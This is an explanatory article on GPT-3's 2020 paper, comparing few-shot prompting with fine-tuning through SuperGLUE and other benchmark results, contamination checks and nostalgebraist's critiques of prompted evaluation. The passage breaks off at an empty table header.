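# GPT-3 and the 2020 debate over fine-tuning, few-shot prompting and general intelligence

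## What was GPT-3, and what did it mean to use it without fine-tuning?

GPT-3 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of a text from what precedes it. The San Francisco company OpenAI built it and described it on 28 May 2020 in a paper with 31 authors, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The model has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which was about ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. At the time, researchers usually trained a model further for each new task, a step called fine-tuning. Brown, Mann and colleagues instead left the model unchanged and wrote a short instruction or a few solved examples into the text it had to continue. GPT-3's size drew attention, but much of the argument was about this way of using it, and within days readers were disagreeing about whether skipping fine-tuning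 mattered.

### Predicting the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next in some real text, and the measure of the error is the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

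Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $N$ is the number of tokens. If the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.69 to the sum, compared with about 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred. The training algorithm calculates whether to raise or lower each parameter to reduce the loss, adjusts them all slightly, and moves on to more text. Pretraining is this procedure run on an enormous body of text, without a particular task in mind. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next.

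Lowering the loss on next-word prediction pushes a model to pick up useful skills, including some grammar, some arithmetic, and some ability to tell whether a writer liked a film. Subbiah, one of the paper's lead authors, gives an example in the lecture slides *GPT-3*. After "That movie was terrible. I'd give it", a good predictor has to rate "1 star" as more likely than "5 stars". It also has to prefer "4" to "5" after "2 + 2 =", and "the cat sat" to "the cat sats".

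### Sorting film reviews by fine-tuning

Between 2018 and 2020 the standard routine had two steps, and Google's BERT is the best-known example. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first pretrained the model on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. BERT differs slightly from GPT-3 in that it never learns to continue a text from left to right. Its pretraining selects 15% of the tokens, hides most of them, and has the model recover the originals from the words on both sides.

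The second step was fine-tuning. For example, a standard collection called SST-2 has about 67,000 training sentences from film reviews, which people have labelled as positive or negative. To train BERT to predict these labels, Devlin and colleagues added a small output layer that produces a score for each label. They then ran the sentences through the model three times, adjusting every parameter (340 million in the larger version) to reduce the errors. This took at most an hour on one Cloud TPU, a Google machine for training neural networks. The fine-tuned model labelled 94.9% of the test sentences correctly. For a different task, such as answering questions about a passage, they started again from the pretrained model with a different labelled set, so each task had its own model.

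T5, another Google model, came a year later and had up to 11 billion parameters. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, removed the special output layer by turning every task into text. For a film review, the input began with the tag "sst2 sentence:" and the model was trained to write "positive" or "negative". This closely resembles prompting, but the tag didn't explain the task, and the model learned what it meant from labelled examples during training.

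### Sorting film reviews by prompting

GPT-3 can be used without the second step. The user writes a prompt, which is the text the model is to continue, and stops where the answer should go. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives a film-review prompt in which "Subpar acting." is labelled Negative, "Beautiful film." is labelled Positive, and "Amazing." has its label left blank. The model assigns probabilities to the next token as it always does, and whoever runs the test takes the more probable of "Positive" and "Negative" as the answer.

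The number of solved examples in the prompt gives the method its name.

| Method | What the model receives | Labelled reviews needed | Do the parameters change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Further training on labelled reviews, then each new review by itself | Typically thousands or more; 67,000 for BERT | Yes |
| Zero-shot | An instruction and the new review | None | No |
| One-shot | An instruction, one labelled review and the new review | One | No |
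| Few-shot | Several labelled reviews, with or without an instruction, and the new review | Typically 10 to 100 | No |

Because the parameters stay fixed, the examples affect the model's output only while they are in the prompt, so the user has to send them again with every new review. But the user can use a single copy of the model for every task and switch tasks by changing the prompt. Brown and colleagues called this use of the prompt in-context learning. They used a broader term, "meta-learning", for pretraining and prompting together, and said they were not taking a position on whether the model learns a task from the prompt or only recognises one it has seen before.

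The table's count of labelled examples slightly favours few-shot prompting, because it leaves out the labelled questions used to choose how many examples to put in a prompt. Where a task had a spare set of such questions, Brown and colleagues used it to test several numbers of examples and kept the number that worked best.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" did not report results on SST-2, but Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-3 on it in early 2021. The full-sized model got 71.6% right with no examples, 93.3% with one and 95.6% with eight, with the last two figures averaged over five random choices of examples. The eight-example score is level with fine-tuned BERT's and used a tiny fraction of the labels. The BERT and GPT-3 tests were not matched, so a difference of under a point is not meaningful. The zero-shot score probably understates the model's ability, because the prompt was a bare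 template with no instruction and gave little hint that the answer should be a verdict on the film. Sorting reviews is also one of the easier language tasks, and on many harder ones GPT-3 with a prompt stayed well behind fine-tuned models.

### A larger GPT-2

GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. At each position in a text, a transformer uses a mechanism called attention to weigh information from other positions. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. About 60% came from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from English Wikipedia.

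GPT-3 has a context window, the most text it can handle at a time, of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. The instruction, the examples, the new input and the answer must all fit inside it. Dozens of one-sentence reviews fit, but if each review is 300 tokens long, there is room for only five examples. A user with 67,000 labelled reviews can therefore show GPT-3 only a tiny fraction of them in a prompt.

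GPT-3's design was almost the same as that of GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced in February 2019 and which had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many. The one structural change was that some of GPT-3's layers restrict attention to nearby text, which saves computation. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), who had written a good deal about GPT-2 and ran a bot built on it, called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". That is an accurate description of the architecture, and Brown and colleagues said much the same about their own approach.

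Prompting was not new either. OpenAI had already got GPT-2 to summarize texts by adding "tl;dr" to the end, though the summaries were poor. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that prompting had so far performed far worse than fine-tuning. But earlier work had found that loss falls smoothly as models grow, and they thought the ability to use a prompt might improve in the same way. To test this, they trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and used "GPT-3" on its own to mean the largest.

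Brown and colleagues said that GPT-3 could in principle be fine-tuned, but they left that for later because they wanted to measure what the model could do without being trained for a specific task. "Without fine-tuning" therefore describes how they used GPT-3 in 2020 rather than a limit of the model, and a low score with a particular prompt doesn't necessarily mean that the model is incapable of doing better.

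### Why do without fine-tuning?

Brown and colleagues gave three reasons for avoiding fine-tuning. The simplest was that each new task needed its own set of labelled examples, usually thousands to hundreds of thousands of them, to get good results. Labelled film reviews already existed, but a large labelled set would be hard to collect for critiquing a short story, which is one of their examples.

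"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also warns about spurious patterns, which are features that accompany the right answer in the training data but don't make it right. A large model can easily learn such patterns, and a narrow training set contains a lot of them. The model can then do well on test questions from the same source and badly elsewhere, in which case its benchmark score exaggerates its ability.

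Film reviews provide a good test of this. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to rewrite reviews so that the verdict was reversed and as little else as possible changed. A simple linear classifier trained on about 1,700 of the original reviews associated "romantic" with good reviews and "horror" with bad ones. It scored 80% on original reviews but 51%, about chance, on the rewritten ones. BERT, fine-tuned on the same reviews, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%.

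On this task, a large pretrained model held up rather well under fine-tuning, which the worry would not predict. It did much worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy at this fell from 72.2% to 39.7% when people had rewritten the first sentence of each pair. Training on half a million pairs raised both figures but still left a gap of 36 points. The danger was real in 2020, but it varied a great deal from task to task.

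Prompting reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. A model that never trains on a narrow dataset can't learn that dataset's quirks, but Brown and colleagues acknowledged that it could still learn any pattern widespread in the pretraining text. A prompt can also bias the model's answers. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured whichever label appeared most often, or last, among the examples.

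The remaining reason was that people can often do a new language task given only an instruction or a couple of examples. Asked whether a sentence describes something happy or sad, a person can answer right away, and most people can give a third example of bravery after seeing two. Brown and colleagues took the need for large labelled datasets as a sign that existing methods were missing something, and they wanted systems that could move between tasks as easily as people do.

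The comparison covers only how much instruction a person and GPT-3 each need for a task after their general learning. A person already has years of language and experience, and GPT-3 had been trained on 300 billion tokens of text, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. Even within this limited comparison, Brown and colleagues thought one-shot and sometimes zero-shot tests were the fairest match to human performance, although they highlighted the few-shot results.

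### From paper to prize in 2020

- 28 May: the paper came out. Outsiders had its text, graphs and sample outputs to go on, and nostalgebraist's criticism, written before the month was over, was a response to those.
- 11 June: OpenAI (2020) opened a private beta of an API, a service through which approved users could send text to the model and get a continuation back. The company kept the parameters to itself, citing revenue, the cost of running such large models and the risk of misuse. It told users they could "program" the service with a few examples, and also offered further training on users' own data, so the commercial product did not depend on prompting alone.
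- July: beta testers filled social media with demonstrations. *Generation Text*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists business memos, blog posts, tweets and computer code among them. People tend to post their successes, so the demonstrations gave a better idea of what GPT-3 could do at its best than of how often it did it.
- August: the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a set of prompts that GPT-3 had continued with nonsense, mostly about everyday physical and social situations.
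- 7 December: OpenAI's researchers presented the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where it was one of three winners of the best paper award. The award committee, as NeurIPS (2020) reported, called it "a very surprising result" that a language model could do so well on so many problems with no additional training.

By then three verdicts on GPT-3 were in circulation, and they were about different things. nostalgebraist, who admired language models, argued that the paper and the method of few-shot prompting were overrated. *Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, argued that the model itself was underrated, since benchmark graphs conveyed its abilities badly and still larger models looked likely to outdo it. Other critics thought the model was mislabelled, because they denied that skill at continuing text amounted to understanding or to a form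 of general intelligence.

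## How did GPT-3 score against fine-tuned models in 2020?

With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 slightly outscored a fine-tuned BERT on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English tests, but it fell far short of the best fine-tuned model. It beat every fine-tuned model at answering trivia questions but did no better than guessing on some other tasks. Brown and colleagues tested it on more than two dozen existing datasets and on new tasks such as arithmetic and unscrambling words, so both admirers and critics could find results to support their views.

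### The SuperGLUE scores

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues assembled the eight tests in *SuperGLUE* (2019) because models had overtaken the human score on an earlier set, GLUE, in little more than a year. They wanted tests that most college-educated English speakers could pass but the models of 2019 could not. The overall score is the simple average of the eight results. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how researchers came to treat that score as a general marker of progress in language understanding.

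GPT-3 scored 71.8, compared with 69.0 for BERT-Large after fine-tuning. The best fine-tuned model scored 89.0, just under the human estimate of 89.8. A program that always gives the most common answer scores 47.1, so the useful part of the scale starts there.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. The table below lists the tasks in order, from GPT-3's largest win over BERT-Large to its largest loss. CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD each have two measures, and the table gives the mean of the two, which the overall score also uses.

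| Task | What it asks | Training examples | GPT-3, few-shot | BERT-Large, fine-tuned | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Which of two sentences is the likelier cause or effect of a third? | 400 | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| ReCoRD | Which name is missing from a statement about a news article? | 101,000 | 90.7 | 71.7 | 92.9 |
| WSC | Which person or thing does a pronoun refer to? | 554 | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
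| MultiRC | Which of several answers to a question about a paragraph are true? | 5,100 | 53.0 | 47.1 | 75.3 |
| BoolQ | Is the answer to a question about a passage yes or no? | 9,427 | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
| RTE | Does one text imply another? | 2,500 | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| CB | Does a text imply a statement, contradict it or leave it open? | 250 | 63.8 | 79.7 | 95.4 |
| WiC | Does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | 6,000 | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
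| Average | | about 125,000 in all | 71.8 | 69.0 | 89.0 |

One COPA question asks whether "My body cast a shadow over the grass" happened because the sun was rising or because the grass was cut. GPT-3 got 92% of COPA questions right, within three points of the best fine-tuned model. One WiC question asks whether "board" means the same in "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows". GPT-3 got 49.4% of WiC questions right, while random guessing would get 50%.

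Brown and colleagues tried several wordings of the WiC prompt, and none worked well. They noticed that RTE and CB, two other tasks where GPT-3 was behind, also involve comparing two pieces of text. They suggested that GPT-3 might struggle with such comparisons because, unlike BERT, it reads only from left to right.

GPT-3 beat BERT-Large on WSC mainly because BERT-Large did so poorly. BERT-Large scored 64.6, slightly below the 65.1 it would have scored by always giving the more common answer, so it had learned nothing useful from its 554 training examples. Without WSC, GPT-3's lead in the overall average shrinks from 2.8 points to about one.

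### How much data did each model have?

GPT-3 had 32 solved examples in its prompt for each task, or 256 over the eight tasks, because more would not reliably fit. BERT-Large was fine-tuned on the full training sets, which had about 125,000 examples, 101,000 of them in ReCoRD. The totals exaggerate the difference on some tasks, because each task had its own copy of BERT. The copy for CB was trained on 250 examples, about eight times as many as GPT-3 had, and for COPA the ratio was about 12 to one.

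The size of this gap is a poor predictor of which model won. On CB, where the gap was smallest, GPT-3 lost by 16 points. On ReCoRD, where BERT-Large had 3,000 times as many examples, GPT-3 won by 19 points. The format of the task probably matters more. GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word, which is close to filling in a missing name or choosing the likelier of two sentences, but not to judging whether a word has the same meaning in two different uses.

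The figure of 32 examples per task also understates how much labelled data the evaluation used. For six of the eight tasks, Brown and colleagues drew a new random set of 32 examples for every test question. Each answer depended on only 32, but the whole run used far more than 256 (32 for each of the eight tasks). A user with only 32 labelled examples would have to use the same set for every question, and the score could depend on which examples were in it. Brown and colleagues told other researchers that the choice of examples made little difference to the scores.

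"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also reported that GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to overtake BERT-Large. This claim is less reliable than the main result because it compares GPT-3's scores on the development questions, which researchers use for tuning, with BERT-Large's scores on the test questions. With 32 examples, GPT-3 scored 73.2 on the development questions and 71.8 on the test questions. That 1.4-point gap is half of GPT-3's lead over BERT-Large on the test questions.

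### A small model with 32 examples

In September 2020, *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) showed that a small model can do this well with far fewer labelled examples than BERT-Large's 125,000. Schick and Schütze used ALBERT, a relative of BERT with 223 million parameters, and gave it 32 labelled examples per task.

Schick and Schütze's method, pattern-exploiting training, turns each task into a sentence with a blank. For BoolQ, the passage and question might be followed by "Answer:" and a gap, which the model learns to fill with "yes" or "no". They fine-tuned several copies of the model on different wordings, used those copies to label up to 20,000 unlabelled examples, and trained a final model on those labels. The final model averaged 74.0 on the SuperGLUE test, or 75.4 when they repeated the labelling in rounds. GPT-3 is 785 times as large and scored 71.8.

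The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-3 because Schick and Schütze's method used extra unlabelled text, although they got similar performance without it. Their method also takes several hours of training on one graphics processor for SuperGLUE, while GPT-3 needs no further training once it has been pretrained. But their result does mean that a model didn't have to be giant to learn from a few dozen labels.

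ALBERT reads in both directions, as BERT does, but it also scored at chance on WiC (50.7%) when given 32 examples instead of the 6,000 BERT-Large had. So GPT-3's failure there may be due less to reading left to right than to the task, which seems too hard to convey in 32 examples.

### Trivia, exams and reading

Results varied just as widely outside SuperGLUE. In the next table, the TriviaQA and RACE figures are percentages of correct answers. The others are F1 scores, which measure how much the wording of the model's answer overlaps with that of the expected answer.

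| Test | What it asks | GPT-3, few-shot | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General-knowledge questions | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| CoQA | Questions from a conversation about a passage | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| RACE | Multiple-choice questions from high-school English exams | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| QuAC | A student's questions to a teacher about a text | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| DROP | Questions about a passage that need counting or arithmetic | 36.5 | 89.1 |

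GPT-3's clearest win over fine-tuning was on TriviaQA, which asks questions such as which 20th-century artist painted "Nude Descending a Staircase". Even with no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 64.3% right without searching any documents. The best fine-tuned model that also worked without documents, a version of T5, scored 60.5%, while a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents scored 68.0%. GPT-3 had 16 times T5's parameters and was trained on a broad sweep of the web, so it makes sense that it would hold more facts.

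GPT-3 also compared better with fine-tuned models on TriviaQA than on two similar tests. On Natural Questions, which Brown and colleagues thought tended to test fine details from Wikipedia, GPT-3 got 29.9%, while T5, answering without documents, got 36.6%. On WebQuestions, GPT-3 got 41.5% and T5 got 44.7%.

GPT-3's scores on reading tests depended heavily on the form of the answer. On CoQA, a dialogue about a text, it came within three points of the human score. On QuAC, a similar dialogue in which the model must select its answer from the text, it scored 13 points below a baseline built on ELMo, a language model older than BERT. On DROP, it beat the test's original baseline, a fine-tuned BERT, but scored more than 50 points below the best system.

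ANLI uses the same kind of question as CB, but its creators selected questions to make existing models fail. GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on its three rounds, where guessing gets about 33%. The third round was hard for all the models, and GPT-3's score on it was almost halfway between guessing and the best fine-tuned score.

### Could people spot GPT-3's news articles?

None of these tests measures how well a model writes, so Brown and colleagues tested whether people could tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones. They took the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from the news site newser.com and had GPT-3 write an article of about 200 words for each, with three earlier news articles in the prompt as examples. About 80 Americans then took a quiz in which people had written roughly half the articles and GPT-3 the other half. They rated each article on a five-point scale from "very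 likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle.

Excluding "I don't know" answers, people were right 52% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 54%), compared with 50% for guessing. To check that participants were making an effort, Brown and colleagues gave another group articles from a deliberately bad model, and those people were right 86% of the time. With GPT-3 articles of about 500 words, based on Reuters stories, people were again right 52% of the time.

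The 52% covers judgements of the human articles as well as the machine-written ones, so it does not mean that 48% of GPT-3's articles fooled people. Only 12% of judgements were correct for GPT-3's article about a split in the United Methodist Church. Its article about the actor Joaquin Phoenix's dinner jacket was the easiest to spot, with 61% correct.

Participants were told not to look anything up, which matters because GPT-3's only information about the events was the title and subtitle, and it invented the rest. The experiment shows that GPT-3 could imitate the style of a short news item well enough to pass with ordinary readers. It does not show that the articles were accurate, or that they would have fooled an editor or a reader with a search engine. It also included no fine-tuned model, so it can't help decide between prompting and fine-tuning.

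### Had GPT-3 already seen the questions?

Many benchmarks draw on public web pages, as did most of GPT-3's training text. If that text included test questions and their answers, a high score could reflect memorization. Before training, Brown and colleagues tried to find and delete passages that shared a run of 13 words with any of their benchmarks. A bug left some overlaps in place, mainly in long documents such as books. They discovered the bug only after training, when starting again would have cost too much.

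They therefore measured the effect of this overlap afterwards. For most benchmarks, they flagged every question that shared eight to 13 consecutive words with the training text, depending on how long the questions were. They then scored GPT-3 on only the unflagged questions. If memorization had inflated the original score, this "clean" score should be lower.

A search for overlap with GPT-3's training text flagged more than half the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, but GPT-3 usually scored almost the same when the flagged questions were removed. On TriviaQA, it scored 71.2% on all the questions and 71.3% on the unflagged ones. Many of the flags were false alarms. In QuAC and DROP, for instance, the search flagged over 90% of the questions, but in every case that Brown and colleagues inspected, the training text contained the passage without the questions and answers.

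Brown and colleagues marked two results with an asterisk because some test questions may have appeared in the training text. One was Winograd, an older set of pronoun puzzles related to WSC. The training text contained 132 of its 273 items, and GPT-3 scored 2.6% lower on the questions not flagged for overlap. The other was PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense on which GPT-3 had beaten the best fine-tuned model by 82.8% to 79.4%. It scored 79.3% on the unflagged questions in PIQA's development set, so its apparent lead may depend on the flagged ones. Brown and colleagues suspected that the flagged questions were easier, since a model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, but they said they could not prove it. They left out five language-modelling and reading benchmarks because the training text contained almost all of them.

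Brown and colleagues acknowledged that the clean questions might happen to be easier than the flagged ones, which could cancel out the effect of memorisation. They thought this unlikely across so many benchmarks. A search for identical words also can't find questions that are worded differently in the training text. Still, contamination is a poor explanation for the SuperGLUE average. The search flagged only three of COPA's 100 development questions, and on BoolQ, where it flagged 60%, the clean score was no lower. Brown and colleagues also noted that developers commonly trained large models without such a check, so contamination may have affected the fine-tuned scores too.

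### Two readings of the same table

An admirer could say that GPT-3 matched BERT-Large with 32 examples per task and no change to its parameters. Prompting had worked far less well a year earlier. Without examples, GPT-2 had scored 4% on Natural Questions and 55 on CoQA, while GPT-3 scored 14.6% and 81.5. People who had only a few labelled examples and didn't want to train a model now had a usable option for many tasks.

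A sceptic could say that GPT-3 had only matched BERT-Large, a model from 2018, despite being about 500 times its size and using nearly 600 times as much computation in training. T5 used about a tenth of GPT-3's training computation, and fine-tuned models of its kind scored 17 points higher than GPT-3 on SuperGLUE.

Both descriptions are accurate, but one assumes that labelled examples are scarce and the other that computing power is. For anyone with a few thousand labels and a single well-defined task, the 2020 scores clearly favoured fine-tuning. Schick and Schütze's result also weakens the admirer's case, because it shows that people with few labels did not necessarily need a huge model. However, only GPT-3 reached this level on so many tasks with one unchanged set of parameters.

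The table can't show whether model size or prompting caused the shortfall, because GPT-3 differs from BERT-Large and T5 in both. Separating the two would require a score for a fine-tuned GPT-3, but Brown and colleagues had left fine-tuning for later.

### What became of the benchmarks

Less than two years after SuperGLUE's launch, a model had passed the human average on the benchmark. In March 2021 the AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, listed Microsoft's DeBERTa at the top with 90.3, compared with 89.8 for humans. The report cautioned that a higher average did not mean the model beat people on all eight tasks, and suggested that researchers might need a harder replacement.

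This is usually called saturation. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when scores have hit a ceiling and the top models are statistically indistinguishable. Saturation has happened often enough that researchers now study it directly, in papers such as *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). By 2021, the top SuperGLUE scores were already so close to the maximum that the benchmark is of no use for ranking the leading models of 2026.

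## Did few-shot prompting understate what GPT-3 could do?

Few-shot prompting understated what GPT-3 could do on at least two tasks, and by a wide margin on one of them. *LoRA* (2021), a paper about a way to fine-tune large models with fewer computing resources, reports GPT-3's scores with both methods. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, GPT-3 got 40.6% right with a prompt and 89.5% after fine-tuning.

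nostalgebraist had argued since May 2020 that prompts were a poor way to find out what GPT-3 knew, though at the time he had no fine-tuned GPT-3 to point to. Researchers call the general problem elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it has. Experiments in 2020 and 2021 found that prompted scores can mislead in both directions. They can be far below what the model is able to do, and they can also be higher than someone with only a handful of labelled examples should expect.

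### A disappointing paper about an impressive model

nostalgebraist wrote *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* immediately after OpenAI's paper came out. He was an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, and he thought transformers were extremely interesting. His complaint was that the paper did a bad job of showing why.

He started from the premise that GPT-3 was a larger GPT-2. Brown and colleagues had listed six earlier transformers, ranging from 213 million to 17 billion parameters, and GPT-3 was the next in the series. He thought GPT-2 was arguably a fundamental advance because it showed the power of much larger transformers when people didn't know about it, but by 2020 everyone did.

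His next premise was that the paper mostly showed GPT-3 doing what fine-tuned models could already do. Most of its experiments used standard benchmarks, which he thought had become goals in themselves. He had enjoyed GPT-2's benchmark results as a stunt, because nobody had fine-tuned the model for the tests. GPT-3 did somewhat better, but he didn't think the improvement taught anyone much about language understanding.

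The SuperGLUE average supports this premise, since GPT-3 finished only slightly ahead of BERT-Large, but on TriviaQA GPT-3 beat every fine-tuned model. nostalgebraist also found one experiment in the paper more remarkable than most of the benchmarks. Brown and colleagues had given GPT-3 definitions of made-up words, such as "farduddle" for jumping up and down really fast, and asked for a sentence using each one. Developmental linguists set children similar tasks, and earlier language models had struggled with them. GPT-3 succeeded all six times, but the paper didn't follow this up with a larger sample or a comparison across model sizes.

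The last premise was that few-shot prompting handicapped GPT-3. On SuperGLUE, he wrote, GPT-3 "just does okay with its dominant hand tied behind its back". He also noticed that on one graph the score hardly rose after the first example in the prompt, and doubted that the model was learning much from the examples. Later that summer he compared the paper to a report on a superintelligent alien whose discoverers mention only that it scores about 100 on an IQ test while blackout drunk and playing eight games of chess.

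These premises support a verdict on the paper, and they could all be true even if GPT-3 was a very capable model. If anything, the last premise implies that the model was better than its scores.

### What he withdrew and what he kept

In a later review of his own post, nostalgebraist said that it held up well but took back several points. He no longer cared whether the model deserved the name "GPT-3". He had described the GPT-3 paper as about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable in 2020. He now called that "just wrong", because the jump in size was larger than earlier ones and it was worth knowing what happened, even if the answer was nothing very new. He had also written as though researchers agreed that large transformers were basically like small ones. He still believed they were, but accepted that the question was in dispute.

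The most important correction was about OpenAI's intentions. He had assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice and that the paper used it only to illustrate the model's properties. OpenAI's release of the API, which let customers use few-shot prompting, "blindsided" him. This weakens the 2020 post more than he allowed. For a customer who prompts the model but never trains it, the prompted score is the relevant one, and a tie with BERT-Large without any training is a useful result.

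He still thought that calling few-shot prompting "meta-learning" had confused people, and that the paper spent most of its time reproducing BERT's results when GPT-3 could probably do new things. He called a tie with BERT "an inadvertent argument against prompting as a technique", since a model 500 times as large should have done better if prompts drew on all its abilities.

### Food at the end of the maze

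In *larger language models may disappoint you*, an unfinished draft published in November 2021, nostalgebraist described what a better test would look like. An experimenter who wants to know whether a mouse can solve a maze puts food at the end, so that a mouse that can solve it has a reason to. He called this "ecological evaluation", a term he made up because he didn't know the standard one.

Few-shot prompting could understate what GPT-3 could do, because GPT-3 was trained to predict how a text continues, whether or not the continuation is correct. The people who wrote its training text were often ignorant, careless or joking, and to predict their writing well, a model has to reproduce their mistakes. A wrong answer to a prompt may therefore be a good prediction of what a person would have written next, even if the model could also have produced the right answer.

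Ecological evaluation changes what the model, or a system containing it, gets rewarded for. One way is to use the language model as the reading component of an agent that has to read text to succeed in some environment, and train the agent by reward. A simpler way is to fine-tune the model on labelled examples of the ability being tested. In either case, the experimenter can adjust all the model's parameters, or leave them fixed and train a small extra component.

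nostalgebraist described several ways in which prompted scores go wrong:

- **The model may misread the request.** It can be perfectly able to translate a sentence and still not pick up that the prompt calls for a translation. This makes its ability look lower than it is.
- **Larger models are better at guessing the request.** When a larger model scores higher, some of the gain may come from understanding the prompt, and readers tend to credit all of it to the task. This makes the benefit of size look greater than it is.
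- **A person writes and improves the prompt.** The score then belongs partly to that person's knowledge of language. It also depends on effort, and researchers may put more effort into prompts for a new, large model than for an old, small one.

He noticed an odd split among researchers. Those who fine-tuned models generally used small ones and wanted practical results, while those who cared about what very large models could do mostly relied on prompts or on whether the output felt smart.

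Fine-tuning might teach the model something new, in which case the test measures the training as well as the model. nostalgebraist doubted that this mattered much. Other researchers had got the benefits of full fine-tuning by adjusting only a model's bias terms, which are constants added at various points in the calculation. He took this to mean that fine-tuning mainly makes existing patterns more or less prominent.

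A commenter on the post, evhub, raised the opposite worry. A model might have an ability that the training method fails to reach, so a low score after fine-tuning wouldn't prove that the ability was missing either. nostalgebraist replied that every test has this weakness. A student who knows the material can fail a maths exam on a bad day, but one who doesn't know it will almost never get full marks. The advantage of training, he said, is that an optimisation procedure is "leaving money on the table" if it doesn't use an ability that would help. That is a good reason to expect training to find more than a prompt does, but it doesn't guarantee that training will succeed, and results from smaller models suggest that evhub's worry was serious.

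### GPT-3 before and after fine-tuning

In the 2021 draft, nostalgebraist thought the comparison between GPT-3 and BERT-Large meant that either GPT-3 was far smarter than prompting could show, or making a model 500 times as large had added hardly any intelligence. He wrote that no one knew which. When he published it, he added a note saying that this was too strong, because a new method had made smaller GPT models competitive with BERT, though he knew of no similar results for GPT-3.

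*LoRA* had come out five months earlier, and its appendix compares prompting with fine-tuning on GPT-3 itself. With six solved examples in the prompt, two for each possible answer, GPT-3 scored 40.6% on MNLI, which was not far above the third that guessing would get and less than half its score after fine-tuning.

The other task was RTE, the SuperGLUE test of whether one text implies another. *LoRA* lists 69.0% for the prompted model and 85.4% for the fine-tuned one. That comparison slightly overstates the gain, because the first score is from the test questions and the second is from the development questions. Schick and Schütze list GPT-3's prompted score on the development questions as 72.9%, so the gain on the same questions is 12.5 points.

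So GPT-3 was better at these two tasks than its prompted scores implied, but a far smaller model did nearly as well when fine-tuned. *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020) reports that RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT with 355 million parameters, got 89.8% on MNLI and 80.9% on RTE when fine-tuned on the full training sets. Fine-tuned GPT-3, about 500 times as large, was level with it on MNLI and only 4.5 points ahead on RTE. MNLI may have been too easy to separate the two models, and neither task draws much on factual knowledge or fluent writing, at which GPT-3 did best.

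*LoRA* also has some evidence on whether fine-tuning reveals abilities or creates them. Its method leaves GPT-3's original parameters fixed and learns a small correction to add to some of them. Call one of GPT-3's matrices of parameters $W$ and the correction $\Delta W$. To find out whether the correction works on something already in $W$, one can measure how much of $W$ lies along the directions that $\Delta W$ changes, and compare this with the size of $\Delta W$:

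$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F}{\lVert U^{\top} W V\rVert_F}=\frac{6.91}{0.32}\approx 21.5$$

Here $U$ and $V$ hold the four main directions of the correction on each side of the matrix, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ measures a matrix's overall size. The bottom figure would have been 0.02 for random directions and 21.67 for the strongest directions in $W$ itself. The correction therefore strengthened, about twentyfold, directions that were present but weak in GPT-3.

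This fits nostalgebraist's view that fine-tuning amplifies what is already there, but the evidence comes from one matrix in the 48th of GPT-3's 96 layers. A twentyfold change is also large, and someone could reasonably say that a model needing that much adjustment had the ingredients of an ability but not yet the ability itself. The number of labelled examples needed is a more practical guide to whether the ability was already there. If a few dozen are enough for a high score, they can't have taught the model much about language, so most of the ability must have come from pretraining.

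### Small models trained on a few dozen examples

Gao and colleagues ran this kind of test on RoBERTa-large. They gave the model 16 labelled examples for each possible answer and used a development set of the same size to choose settings. They repeated the test with five random samples of the data and averaged the results.

The study compared three ways of using the model. The first followed the GPT-3 paper, with 32 random examples in the prompt and no change to the parameters. The second was ordinary fine-tuning. The third, like Schick and Schütze's method, was fine-tuning on a fill-in-the-blank version of the task. For example, the model saw the review "No reason to watch it." followed by "It was" and a blank, and was trained to fill the blank with "terrible" rather than "great". All the figures below are percentages of correct answers.

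| Task | Always the most common answer | Examples in the prompt | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on a fill-in-the-blank version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
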